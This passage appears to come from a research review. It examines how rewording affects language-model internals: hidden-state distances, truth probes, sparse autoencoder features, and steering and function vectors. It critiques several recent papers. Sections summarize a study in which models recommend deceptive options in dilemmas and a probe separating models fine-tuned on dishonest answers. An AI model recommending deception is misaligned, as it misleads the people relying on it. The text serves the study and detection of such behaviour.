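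They connect this distance to the output with a first-order approximation, which treats the model's response as a straight line near the original hidden state. If g is the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability and d is the difference vector, then

change in log-probability ≈ g · d = ‖g‖ ‖d‖ cos(g, d)

A large distance between two representations allows a large change in the answer but does not make one likely. The change in log-probability is at most ‖g‖ ‖d‖, because a cosine is never larger than 1. If the gradient g has length 0.05 and the difference vector d has length 70, the log-probability could change by up to 3.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm), which would multiply or divide the probability by 33. But if d is nearly at right angles to g, with a cosine of 0.02, the change is only 0.07 nats, or about 7%.

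The approximation holds only for small shifts, and a shift of 70 may not be small. In the middle of a stable region, the gradient is close to 0, so the formula predicts almost no change however far away the second state is, but the answer can still flip if a border lies between the two states. A strict bound would have to use the largest gradient on the straight line between them.

The growing distance is also weak evidence that the representations of prompts with the same meaning become less similar, because Schulte and Rügamer found that hidden states generally get longer with depth. Suppose two vectors have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 in an early layer, and length 150 and a cosine of 0.9 in a late one. The distance between them grows from 1 to 67, although their directions become much more similar. Liu and Chu scaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1 but used raw distances for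 the language models, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

Unrelated prompts also move apart through the layers. In Nikolaou and colleagues' collision test, the smallest distance between any two prompts in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.001 after the first layer to 0.620 after the last. To show that a model disperses paraphrases, a study would have to find that the distances between them grow faster than those between unrelated prompts. Comparisons based on neighbour ranks, which ignore overall scale, suggest that in the middle layers paraphrases instead move closer together relative to unrelated prompts.

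The templates aren't pure paraphrases either. Some end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option or add an instruction to reply with a letter. A good model should predict different next tokens after these endings, so part of the distance between the templates' last-token states reflects those different predictions.

Liu and Chu also tested whether the difference between hidden states causes the difference in answers. They copied the hidden state from one template into a run on another and measured the remaining gap in the log-probability of the correct answer. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap was 2.49 nats without copying. It fell to 1.66 when they copied the state a quarter of the way through the network, 1.06 halfway through and 0.73 at three quarters. Copying at three quarters reduced a twelvefold difference in probability to a twofold one, so the difference in hidden states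 does affect the answers. But copying removes the whole difference vector, so the test can't separate the effect of its length from that of its direction. The larger effect in later layers is also expected, because copying the last token's state after the final layer would make the two outputs identical.

The comparison of different rewordings is more informative about meaning. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A typing error rarely changes what a question means, but it often changes how a word is split into tokens. The distance between two prompts' hidden states therefore partly measures how differently the tokeniser splits them.

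### The same answer by another route

Rewording can change how a model reaches an answer even when the answer stays the same, but a small change in punctuation can also change the answer. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked small models how often "apple" appears in a list of ten apples. Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 when the words were separated by spaces and 10 when they were separated by commas.

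Venkatesh then tried five phrasings of the instruction with the original list. The table shows the number the logit lens ranked highest before and after layer 26, near the end of the network, and the model's final answer.

| Phrasing | Before layer 26 | After layer 26 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("Count the number of times …") | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first | 8 | 8 | 8 |
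| "Tally" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| Simple | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The "how many" and "tally" phrasings both lead to the right answer, but the right number ranks highest before layer 26 in one case and only afterwards in the other. The original and "how many" phrasings look the same before layer 26 and then diverge, so their hidden states must already differ in some way that the highest-ranked number doesn't show.

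With the original phrasing, a linear probe could recover the correct count from every layer after the embedding, almost perfectly in the early and middle layers and slightly less well at the end. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count and that a late feed-forward block overwrites it with a fixed wrong answer, much as late attention heads can bring back the original answer after "not". The block does contribute to the error, because the model's answer changed from 14 to 11 when Venkatesh replaced the block's output with its average output on lists of different words.

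But 11 is still wrong, so this block can't be the only cause. The probe may also have measured the length of the prompt rather than the number of apples. Its training set had one prompt for each number of apples from 3 to 15, and each extra apple makes the prompt one token longer, so either measure would work equally well.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, looked for changes of route in 50 open-weight models. They hid different combinations of words in a question and recorded v, the log-odds of the correct answer, each time. From these values, they calculated how much each group of words contributes only when all its members are present. For "green" and "hand", which together can mean a beginner, this interaction is

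I = v(both) − v(only "green") − v(only "hand") + v(neither)

If the four values are 2.0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, the interaction is 1.4. Most of the score then comes from the combination rather than from either word alone.

The researchers then made trivial changes to the template around the question, such as writing "ANSWERS" instead of "Answers". When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and fewer than 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most strong interactions reversed sign or changed by more than a factor of two. Larger models and instruction-trained models were more stable, and so were models given solved examples in the prompt.

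Part of this instability may come from the arithmetic, because an interaction between k words combines 2^k measurements and their small fluctuations add up. If each measurement varies independently by about 0.1, an interaction between two words varies by about 0.2 and one between eight words by about 1.6. Qin and colleagues did find that interactions between many words are the least stable. The method can also break down any function of the words into interactions, whatever happens inside the network. The results show that a model's responses to incomplete questions depend heavily on the template, which suggests a change of route but doesn't locate one in the layers.

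### Honest and deceptive answers

Some kinds of answer may be easier to change than others. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest has a downside. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise. The model recommends either the honest or the deceptive option. The researchers tested Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

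Yuan and colleagues then paraphrased the dilemma, let the model reason and answer again, or added random noise to its hidden states. All three changes flipped deceptive recommendations more often than honest ones. The researchers infer that deceptive answers occupy smaller or more fragmented regions of the representation space, so that a small change is more likely to move the model out of them.

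Much of the difference in flip rates has a simpler explanation. When the models answered without reasoning, they favoured honesty in about 80% of cases. Suppose a model chose the honest option with 80% probability in every dilemma, independently each time. Asking again would flip 20% of the honest answers and 80% of the deceptive ones, even if the two kinds of hidden state were equally stable. The paraphrases also varied the order of the two options, which complicates the comparison because the models tend to favour the second one.

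Yuan and colleagues' interpolation test largely avoids this problem because it starts from pairs of runs that ended in the same answer. The researchers moved step by step between the two runs' last-layer hidden states and checked whether the probability of that answer stayed above 50%. In Gemma 3 12B, it did for all 192 honest pairs but only 161 of the 192 deceptive ones (84%). In Qwen3 4B, it did for every pair. A small difference appeared only with strong added noise, when the probability stayed above 50% for 90% of the honest pairs and 85% of the deceptive ones.

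The result for Gemma fits the idea of fragmented regions, but its deceptive states also started out less similar to each other than its honest ones, with an average cosine of 0.88 compared with 0.94. The pairs came from different dilemmas, so the deceptive answers may simply have come from more varied situations. Comparing honest and deceptive pairs with the same starting similarity would help distinguish between the two explanations.

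## Do probes and learned features still read the meaning after rewording?

Probes usually still work after a change of style, though less well, and can fail completely when a sentence is negated. A sparse autoencoder's common features nearly always stay active when a text is paraphrased, but its rare ones often switch off.

A probe transfers if it is trained on one wording and still works on another. A property is separable in the new wording if any probe can find it there, even one trained on that wording. A property can be separable even when a probe for it doesn't transfer. Suppose a model represents true and false statements as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in ordinary word order, but as (0, 1) and (0, −1) in reversed word order. A probe trained on the ordinary statements gives every reversed one a score of 0, so it doesn't transfer, but a new probe trained on reversed statements separates the true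 ones from the false ones perfectly.

### When a text becomes unfamiliar

The most extensive test of separability comes from Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They altered true and false statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered text. They used ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families, and three ways of reading truth:

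- a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token
- a small neural network on the same hidden state
- the model's own judgement, from the probabilities it gives to "correct" and "incorrect" after six examples

The alterations were one to five typing errors, stray punctuation marks, unusual word order in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), machine translation into French or Spanish, and negation. To put them on one scale, the researchers measured how unfamiliar each altered text was to the model by its perplexity:

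perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens))

If the model gives each token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. For OLMo, whose training data is public, statements with higher perplexity also tended to contain word sequences that are rarer in that data.

They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On short factual statements, all three methods started at 0.96 or above in Llama 3.1 8B and got worse as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of AUC against perplexity for the neural-network probe in six of the models. More negative numbers mean a steeper fall.

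| Model | Short facts | TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | OpenBookQA (science) | MMLU (exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | +0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | +0.08 |
| OLMo 7B | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 |

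MMLU has the steepest slope in five of the ten models. Question length may be part of the reason. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five MMLU subjects with the longest questions (law, medicine and three kinds of history) also have the steepest slopes.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but with one predictor a standardised slope can't go below −1, so the numbers probably depend on how far perplexity rises. Suppose AUC falls from 0.96 to 0.86 in two models, but perplexity rises by 50 in the first and by only 10 in the second, because the second is better at predicting garbled text. The second model's slope is then five times as steep for the same drop in AUC. This could make the 70-billion-parameter Llama look more fragile than it is. Gemma's flat slopes are ambiguous too, because the AUC of a probe that already barely works can't fall much.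 Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

Two of the alterations don't follow the general pattern. Translation hardly raised perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B but lowered AUC more than its perplexity would predict. Negation changed neither perplexity nor the accuracy of the two probes, though the model's own judgement got worse. Negation isn't a rewording, because it turns true statements into false ones. The researchers trained new probes on the negated statements, so the result shows that truth is still readable there, but not whether the same direction represents truth in the original and negated statements.

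### Lost knowledge or a poor reading?

Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge itself is brittle, because even newly trained probes fail on unfamiliar text. Some of their evidence supports this. On short facts, Llama 3.1 8B's own judgement, which doesn't depend on a probe, declined with a slope of −0.64, faster than the probes did. The decline was also about as steep for exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

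In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, however, the slope on short facts was −1.53 for the neural-network probe and only −0.37 for the model's own judgement. On MMLU the slopes were −5.30 and −0.92. If the model had lost access to the knowledge, its own answers should have worsened about as much as the probe's. The probe was probably reading the wrong layer. The model has 80 layers, and the researchers tested only layers 16, 20, 24 and 28, plus the eighth from last and the last, which leaves out most of the middle. They also chose the best layer on the original statements and kept it for the altered ones, although with typing errors the model might not work out a statement's meaning until a later layer.

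The results also depend on which token the probe reads. Unusual word order changes which word comes last, and stray punctuation can change what the model has to predict at the last token. A probe on a fixed position may then miss information that is still readable at an earlier word. Orgad and colleagues found that the tokens of an answer contain more information about its truth than other positions do. Nobody seems to have repeated Haller and colleagues' experiment with several tokens, so we don't know how much this would help.

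Some alterations also change what the statement claims. One of the short facts, "Indium has the symbol As", becomes a different claim with a single typo in "As". A drop in AUC in such cases is weak evidence about the model's knowledge.

Haller and colleagues didn't test ordinary paraphrases, because they thought it was hard to generate ones that are unfamiliar enough and still keep the meaning. Their results are mainly about garbled, rearranged and translated text.

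### The same medical fact in four styles

More natural rewording reduces a probe's performance less, even when the probe isn't retrained. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write both versions of each question in four styles. They trained a linear probe to tell right answers from wrong ones on 400 questions in textbook style, then tested it on the other 100 in all four styles. The table gives averages over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

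| Style | Perplexity | AUC | Example question (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.775 | "… the most frequently encountered etiology of right-sided heart failure?" |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.728 | "My dad was told he has right-sided heart failure …" |
| Colloquial | 51.6 | 0.696 | "… what actually causes right side heart failure lol" |
| Clinical note | 62.0 | 0.631 | "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" |

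Each prompt ended by asking whether the answer was medically correct, and the probe used the hidden state at the end of that request. The last words were therefore the same in every style, which avoids one of the problems with Haller and colleagues' design.

The probe started only 0.275 above chance, so the average drop of 0.095 removed about a third of its useful signal, and it lost half on clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues are therefore generous in calling the truth direction largely robust to style on the basis of that average. They also picked the best layer for each style using the test questions. When they chose the layer on textbook questions alone, as a user without other examples would have to, the average drop was 0.160. The probe did worse the more unfamiliar the style was, which fits Haller and colleagues' account.

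Changing the dataset hurt the probe's performance more than changing the style did. On questions from another medical exam, its AUC fell to 0.561, and rewriting those questions in the style of the first exam didn't help. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the second exam's wrong answers are more misleading. If so, the probe partly detects how a particular exam constructs its wrong answers.

Adding a phrase to an answer is an even milder change. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) put openings such as "Simply put," before right and wrong answers, and a correctness probe for Qwen2-7B got 7.2% worse. The answers were not otherwise reworded, so this barely tests paraphrasing.

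### A near-perfect probe that failed on paraphrases

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the largest failure. For each of five models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned an "honest" version on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and a "dishonest" version on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe distinguished the two versions by their hidden states, averaged over all tokens, with an AUC of at least 0.9997 for every model.

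Zolfaghari then tested the direction on 106 held-out questions after replacing words, changing the sentence structure, or translating the questions into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to guessing, for every model and all three kinds of paraphrase. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends mostly on how the questions are phrased.

But the probe may never have detected honesty. The two classes came from two different networks, so it could succeed by recognising the network. As a check, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more versions on random data unrelated to honesty, and a probe separated these with an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer on. The direction that separated them was almost at right angles to the honesty direction, with a cosine mostly below 0.05. This is only weak evidence that the original probe detected honesty, because each pair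 of networks may differ in its own direction, and the honesty direction could still reflect some other difference between the honest and dishonest networks.

The texts differed too, since one class contained correct answers and the other wrong ones. Even before fine-tuning, probes on the models separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.84. Differences in content or style may explain this, but answer length doesn't.

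Wording is also an unlikely explanation for the collapse. The same probe had transferred from TruthfulQA to MMLU with an AUC above 0.99 in four models and 0.91 in the fifth. MMLU questions resemble the training questions much less than paraphrases do, so a direction tied to phrasing should have failed on MMLU too. A more likely cause is that the networks changed. Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment, and the networks used in the paraphrase test may have been trained with different settings. A probe that had learned features specific to one pair of networks would fail on another pair whatever the wording. Scoring the original questions with the later networks would settle this, but Zolfaghari doesn't report doing so.

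### Truth directions and "not"

Researchers understand failures caused by negation much better. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network on only affirmative statements to detect which were true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated statements and concluded that it had learned something merely correlated with truth in affirmative sentences. Marks and Tegmark then showed that a linear probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements about one topic works on other topics.

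The second kind of probe clearly uses more than particular words. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's results with those of classifiers that saw only the words and short word sequences in each statement. After training on affirmative and negated statements about cities, the word-based classifier was 50% accurate on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary, no better than chance, while the probes were 96% accurate in Llama 2 13B and 99% in the 70B version.

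A probe trained on only one form of statement can fail badly on another. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on "smaller than" statements, it was 7% accurate in the 13B model and 55% accurate in the 70B model. The word-based classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned that a statement is true when the larger number comes first. The 13B probe seems to have learned a similar rule.

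Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. They approximate the hidden state at the end of a statement as

h ≈ μ + τ · g + τ · p · s

Here μ is the average hidden state for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements, and s is a polarity-sensitive direction, which reverses under negation.

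The product τ · p is +1 when the claim would be true without any "not", and −1 when it would be false. "The Spanish word 'dos' does not mean 'enemy'" is a true negated statement, but its τ · p is −1 because "dos" doesn't mean "enemy". The direction s therefore marks whether the underlying claim is true, while g marks whether the whole sentence is true.

In affirmative statements, the two always agree. True and false statements differ by 2(g + s), so a probe trained on them tends to learn the direction g + s. In negated statements, the difference is 2(g − s), and the probe's score changes by

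(g + s) · 2(g − s) = 2(‖g‖² − ‖s‖²)

If s is longer than g, the result is negative, and the probe rates false negated statements above true ones. For example, g = (1, 0) and s = (0, 2) give −6. If g and s are equally long, the probe performs at chance on negated statements.

Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-sensitive directions in layer 12 of Llama 3 8B from affirmative and negated statements on all but one of six topics, then classified statements on the remaining topic. The general direction was accurate for both forms, while the polarity-sensitive direction was accurate for affirmative statements but almost always wrong for negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B, and the general direction also worked for statements with "and" and "or". A classifier built from the two directions was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate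 on lies that models told in more realistic situations.

Their account also fits the other results. Haller and colleagues' probes worked on negated statements because they were trained on them, and g − s separates true from false in those statements. Mishra and colleagues' medical probe tended to reject correct answers that contained an explicit negation, as a probe based on g + s would. They suggest adding a polarity direction to fix this but haven't tried it.

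### Making probes less dependent on wording

Bürger and colleagues' approach works because the training data separates truth from the form that normally accompanies it. The equivalent for paraphrases would be to train on several wordings. When Mishra and colleagues trained their probe on an equal mix of the four styles, its AUC on the three non-textbook styles rose by 0.061 on average, and by more than 0.12 on clinical notes in two of the models. Its AUC on textbook questions fell by at most 0.03.

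The improvement may not have come from variety, though. Averaged over all four styles, the mixed probe scored 0.729, while a probe trained only on the patients' style scored 0.728. The mix helped mainly with the most unusual style.

A simpler probe can also help. Mishra and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state of wrong answers from that of right ones and used the difference as the probe. Its AUC on clinical notes was 0.070 higher than that of their standard probe. The standard probe has thousands of weights fitted to the training examples, which they think makes it rely too much on the textbook style, while the difference between averages is computed without fitting any weights.

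### Features that switch off

Someone who has worked out what a sparse autoencoder feature represents needs that feature to activate when another text expresses the same meaning in different words. A common measure is the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. If two texts each activate 100 features and share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.

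*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that adding context or wrapping a prompt in extra text changes the set of active features more than small local edits do. In small models, the most specialised features also tend to depend on how the text is written. In GPT-2 Small, the features that respond most selectively to symbolic sums such as "2 + 2" are mostly different from those for "two plus two". The full set of feature values is still more similar for texts on the same topic than for texts on different topics, but a topic such as arithmetic is much broader than the meaning of a sentence.

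One reason features disappear is the way the sparse autoencoder selects them. Many versions give every feature a score, keep the k highest-scoring features, and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 3 and the top four scores are 5, 4, 2.1 and 2.0. If a paraphrase changes the last two to 2.0 and 2.1, the third feature switches off and the fourth switches on, although each score changed by only 0.1.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They averaged each text's hidden states in layer 8 of GPT-2 and counted how many of the text's active features stayed active after a paraphrase. They compared common features, active on at least half of inputs, with rare ones, active on 0.5% to 5%. With 12,288 features and k = 128, common features stayed active 95.6% of the time and rare ones 58.5%. On a larger set of 1,712 paraphrase pairs,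 rare features stayed active 46.7% of the time.

Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the survival of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Changing the dictionary size had almost no effect. A larger k also made the autoencoder reproduce the hidden states more accurately, so a developer who judged it only by that accuracy would choose the setting with the least stable rare features.

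Active features close to the cut-off were the most likely to switch off after a paraphrase. Of those closest to it, 94.1% switched off, compared with 0.6% of those furthest away. In one example, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last rank that counts as active, and fell to 155th in the paraphrase. Huang and colleagues point out that not every loss is an error, because some rare features may represent a particular word or grammatical form that the paraphrase has removed.

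They also tried to train more stable features. Contrastive training to make the vectors of paraphrases similar lowered the survival of rare features from 58.5% to 50.5%. Rewarding the autoencoder for activating the same features on both texts raised it to 65.5%. The best method penalised the autoencoder whenever a feature active in the original didn't score clearly higher in the paraphrase than the features just below the cut-off. This raised survival to 70.7%, and from 46.7% to 55.5% on the larger set, with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the hidden states.

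The gain may not mean that the features track meaning better. Among all active features, the share that were also active in the sentence's own paraphrase rose from 69.0% to 75.5%, but the share that were also active in an unrelated sentence's paraphrase rose almost as much, from about 45% to 51%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from features being active more often, regardless of the text's meaning. The method also had little effect in other models. The survival of rare features rose from 92.9% to 94.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and fell from 64.7% to 63.9% in Gemma 2 9B.

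## Do steering vectors and model edits act on meaning or on wording?

Steering vectors and model edits usually act on both meaning and wording. A steering vector reflects the format of the prompts used to make it as well as their meaning, and editing one fact disturbs other facts more when the questions about them share words with the edited fact. An intervention on meaning alone would have to work equally well on every paraphrase of a sentence and leave alone sentences that look similar but mean something else.

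It is easy to make an intervention that affects every paraphrase, or one that leaves sentences with other meanings alone, but hard to make one that does both. A vector that makes a model refuse every request also makes it refuse every paraphrase of a harmful one, and an edit that responds to one exact string never affects another question. In the triplet tests, a sentence with the same words but a different meaning was often closer to the original than a paraphrase was. An intervention that spreads to similar hidden states will therefore tend to affect that sentence before it affects the paraphrase.

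### How wording gets into a steering vector

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from the hidden states of two sets of prompts at one layer. Positive prompts show a behaviour, such as honesty, and negative prompts show its opposite:

v = average h(positive) − average h(negative)

The subtraction cancels only what the two sets have in common. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, point out that the sets often differ in length, syntax, vocabulary, answer format or task framing, and that the vector may represent these differences instead of the intended concept. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state represents honesty and the second represents the length of the prompt. If the honest prompts average (2, 3) and the dishonest ones (−2, −1), the steering vector is (4, 4), and half of its squared length comes from the difference in prompt length. Adding more prompts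 of the same kind doesn't help, because they have the same difference in length. With prompts of matched length, the vector would be (4, 0).

Wang and colleagues try to match the two sets more closely with a format based on the word game hangman. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", they have it guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account" in one prompt and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" in the other. The shared clues keep the topic constant. A chatbot writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Filters remove pairs with faults such as giving the answer away or differing in length by more than two tokens, which leaves about 130 pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting vector changed the continuation of "The government moved public reserves to the" from "treasury" to "bank".

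They also built vectors for refusal and honesty in this way and compared them with contrastive activation addition, a standard method that uses pairs of multiple-choice answers. Another model rated each response from 0 to 2 for how clearly it showed the target behaviour. A good vector should raise the rating where the behaviour is appropriate and leave it low elsewhere.

| Vector | Refusal: harmful requests | Refusal: harmless prompts | Honesty: leading claims | Honesty: harmless prompts |
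|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Clue lists | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

The clue-list vector had a stronger effect than the multiple-choice vector where the effect was wanted, and about half the rating where it wasn't. Matched wording may not be the reason, because the two prompts in each multiple-choice pair also differ only in the answer. The clue-list vector averages three contrasts for each behaviour, such as honesty against flattery, hedging and sidestepping, and this variety may have helped.

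The experiments with single words support that explanation. A vector from "treasury" to "bank" worked less well when the model would otherwise have written "lender". For three target words that Wang and colleagues examined, the cosines between vectors from different starting words were only about 0.3 to 0.4. On sentences that already suggested the target, averaging five of these vectors raised the rating from 1.28 to 1.46. The averaged vector also had some effect on starting words left out of it, with a rating of 0.59 compared with 0.23 for unrelated sentences.

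### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested how much a steering vector changes when only the prompts used to compute it change. Braun used Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of questions with two possible answers. Each set tests one behaviour, such as preferring 10 dollars now to 100 dollars in a week.

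The seven prompt types combine three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five examples. For each behaviour and prompt type, Braun computed a vector in layer 13 from 250 pairs of prompts and tested it on 500 other questions, always in the same plain format. The vector's effect on a question is how much it raises the score of the answer that matches the behaviour relative to that of the other answer.

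Steering vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet all seven prompt types had a positive average effect of about the same size, and none was clearly best. All seven were also unreliable, with 29% to 43% of the questions moving in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type.

How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on the prompt. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions for the six behaviours easiest to steer, and on around half for the six hardest. Rewriting the prompts is therefore unlikely to fix a vector for a behaviour that is hard to steer.

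The lowest cosines partly reflect what the model is predicting at the token where Braun recorded the hidden state. If the prompt already contains the answer "B", the model predicts the closing bracket, and if no answer is filled in, it predicts "A" or "B". These predictions need different information even if the prompts express the same preference, so differences in wording can't explain the whole gap.

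Braun's results come from one model and one kind of question. Other models may differ, as they did when researchers removed the negation direction.

### How different directions can have similar effects

Two steering vectors can have a low cosine similarity and still have the same effect on a model's answer, because the answer may depend on only a small part of each vector. Adding a vector v to the model's activations changes the difference between two answers' scores by approximately g · v, where g is the gradient of that difference with respect to the activations. For example, if g is (1, 0, 0), the steering vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) each change the difference by about 1, although their cosine similarity is only 0.1. The second and third coordinates could represent the formats of the prompts, which don't affect this answer.

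The vectors may well share a small useful part, since even the lowest cosine that Braun found, 0.07, is several times the typical size for random vectors with 4,096 numbers. This doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the same questions should then go wrong with every vector. Braun found that the average effects on the 36 behaviours were strongly correlated between prompt types, with many correlations above 0.8, but the effects on individual questions were much less consistent, and for some pairs of prompt types the correlation was negative.

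This can happen if the gradient varies between questions. The table gives the effects of two vectors at right angles to each other:

| Question | Gradient | Effect of (1, 0) | Effect of (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −1) | 3 | −1 |
| Second | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Average | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The vectors have the same average effect, and each moves a third of the questions the wrong way, though not the same ones. Braun offers a similar interpretation, that each prompt type gives a different linear approximation of a behaviour the model doesn't represent linearly.

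Later layers respond non-linearly to an added vector, so they can also make the effects of different vectors more similar. If the model has stable regions of the kind described earlier, two vectors that point in different directions could produce the same answer by pushing a hidden state into the same region.

### A warning sign that misses wording

It would be useful to know before steering whether a vector will work. Braun found that vectors are more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of prompts point in similar directions, and when the positive and negative hidden states are clearly separated. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, confirmed this in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, using 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

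ratio = ‖v‖² / (total variance of positive states + total variance of negative states)

The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the spread within each set. It correlated with how strongly a vector steers, with a coefficient between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. In artificial data with a known concept direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the steering vector recovered that direction.

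However, the other features in the artificial data varied independently of the concept. The ratio can't reveal a difference in wording that always accompanies the concept. In the honesty example, the mismatch in prompt length changes the vector from (4, 0) to (4, 4), which doubles its squared length from 16 to 32. If the spread within each set stays the same, the ratio also doubles, even though the vector's cosine with the honesty direction falls from 1 to 0.71.

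Braun's prompts with instructions may be a real case of this. When these prompts had no filled-in answer, vectors computed from only 10 pairs were almost identical to those from the full set for most behaviours. The difference within each pair was therefore similar across pairs, yet these vectors steered no more reliably than the others. The instructions probably added much the same difference to every pair, which would make the vectors consistent without making them represent the behaviour better.

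### Function vectors and concept vectors

Some steering vectors come from the outputs of selected attention heads instead of whole hidden states. Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", a model answers "dirty", although the prompt doesn't name the task. A function vector is a sum of head outputs that can make the model perform such a task in another prompt. Researchers have often treated it as a representation of the concept behind the task, here "antonym".

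In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether function vectors stay the same when the question format changes. They used seven relations between words, including antonyms, plurals and translations, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. The models were two versions of Llama 3.1 and two of Qwen2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

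They used activation patching to find the heads for a function vector. They scrambled the examples in a prompt ("house → cold, eagle → small, clean →"), then replaced one head's output at a time with that head's average output on intact prompts. They built the vector from the heads that most raised the probability of the correct answer, which is "dirty" in this example.

They also built concept vectors, using a different test to choose the heads. They computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts, then selected the heads whose outputs were most consistently similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever their format. A concept vector is the sum of these heads' outputs.

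The two methods selected almost entirely different heads, although in similar layers. They shared none of their top five heads in any of the four models, and only 6 of their top 100 in the largest Llama model. Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In the largest Llama model, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90, so they reflected the format more than the relation.

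To test the vectors' effects, Opiełka and colleagues mixed examples of two tasks in one prompt. For example, some pairs were antonyms, others were English-to-French translations, and the last line was "salty →". Without steering, the largest Llama model most often began to write the French word "salé". The table shows which token's probability rose most when the researchers added an antonym vector, and by how many percentage points.

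| Format of the source prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open questions, French | "su" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice, English | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

Function vectors work better in their original format because patching selects heads for everything that helps produce the right answer, including its language and punctuation. In another format, this information can interfere with the answer. Examples are the token "su", which can begin the French word "sucré" ("sweet"), and the bracket that comes before the answer in the multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors lose less of their effect when the format changes because the selection favours heads whose outputs vary little with format, but this also makes their effect smaller in the original format.

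Concept vectors also did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation. They seem to strengthen a relation that is already present, while function vectors can introduce one. The model may therefore have a representation of "antonym" that is largely independent of format, but not rely on that representation to do the task.

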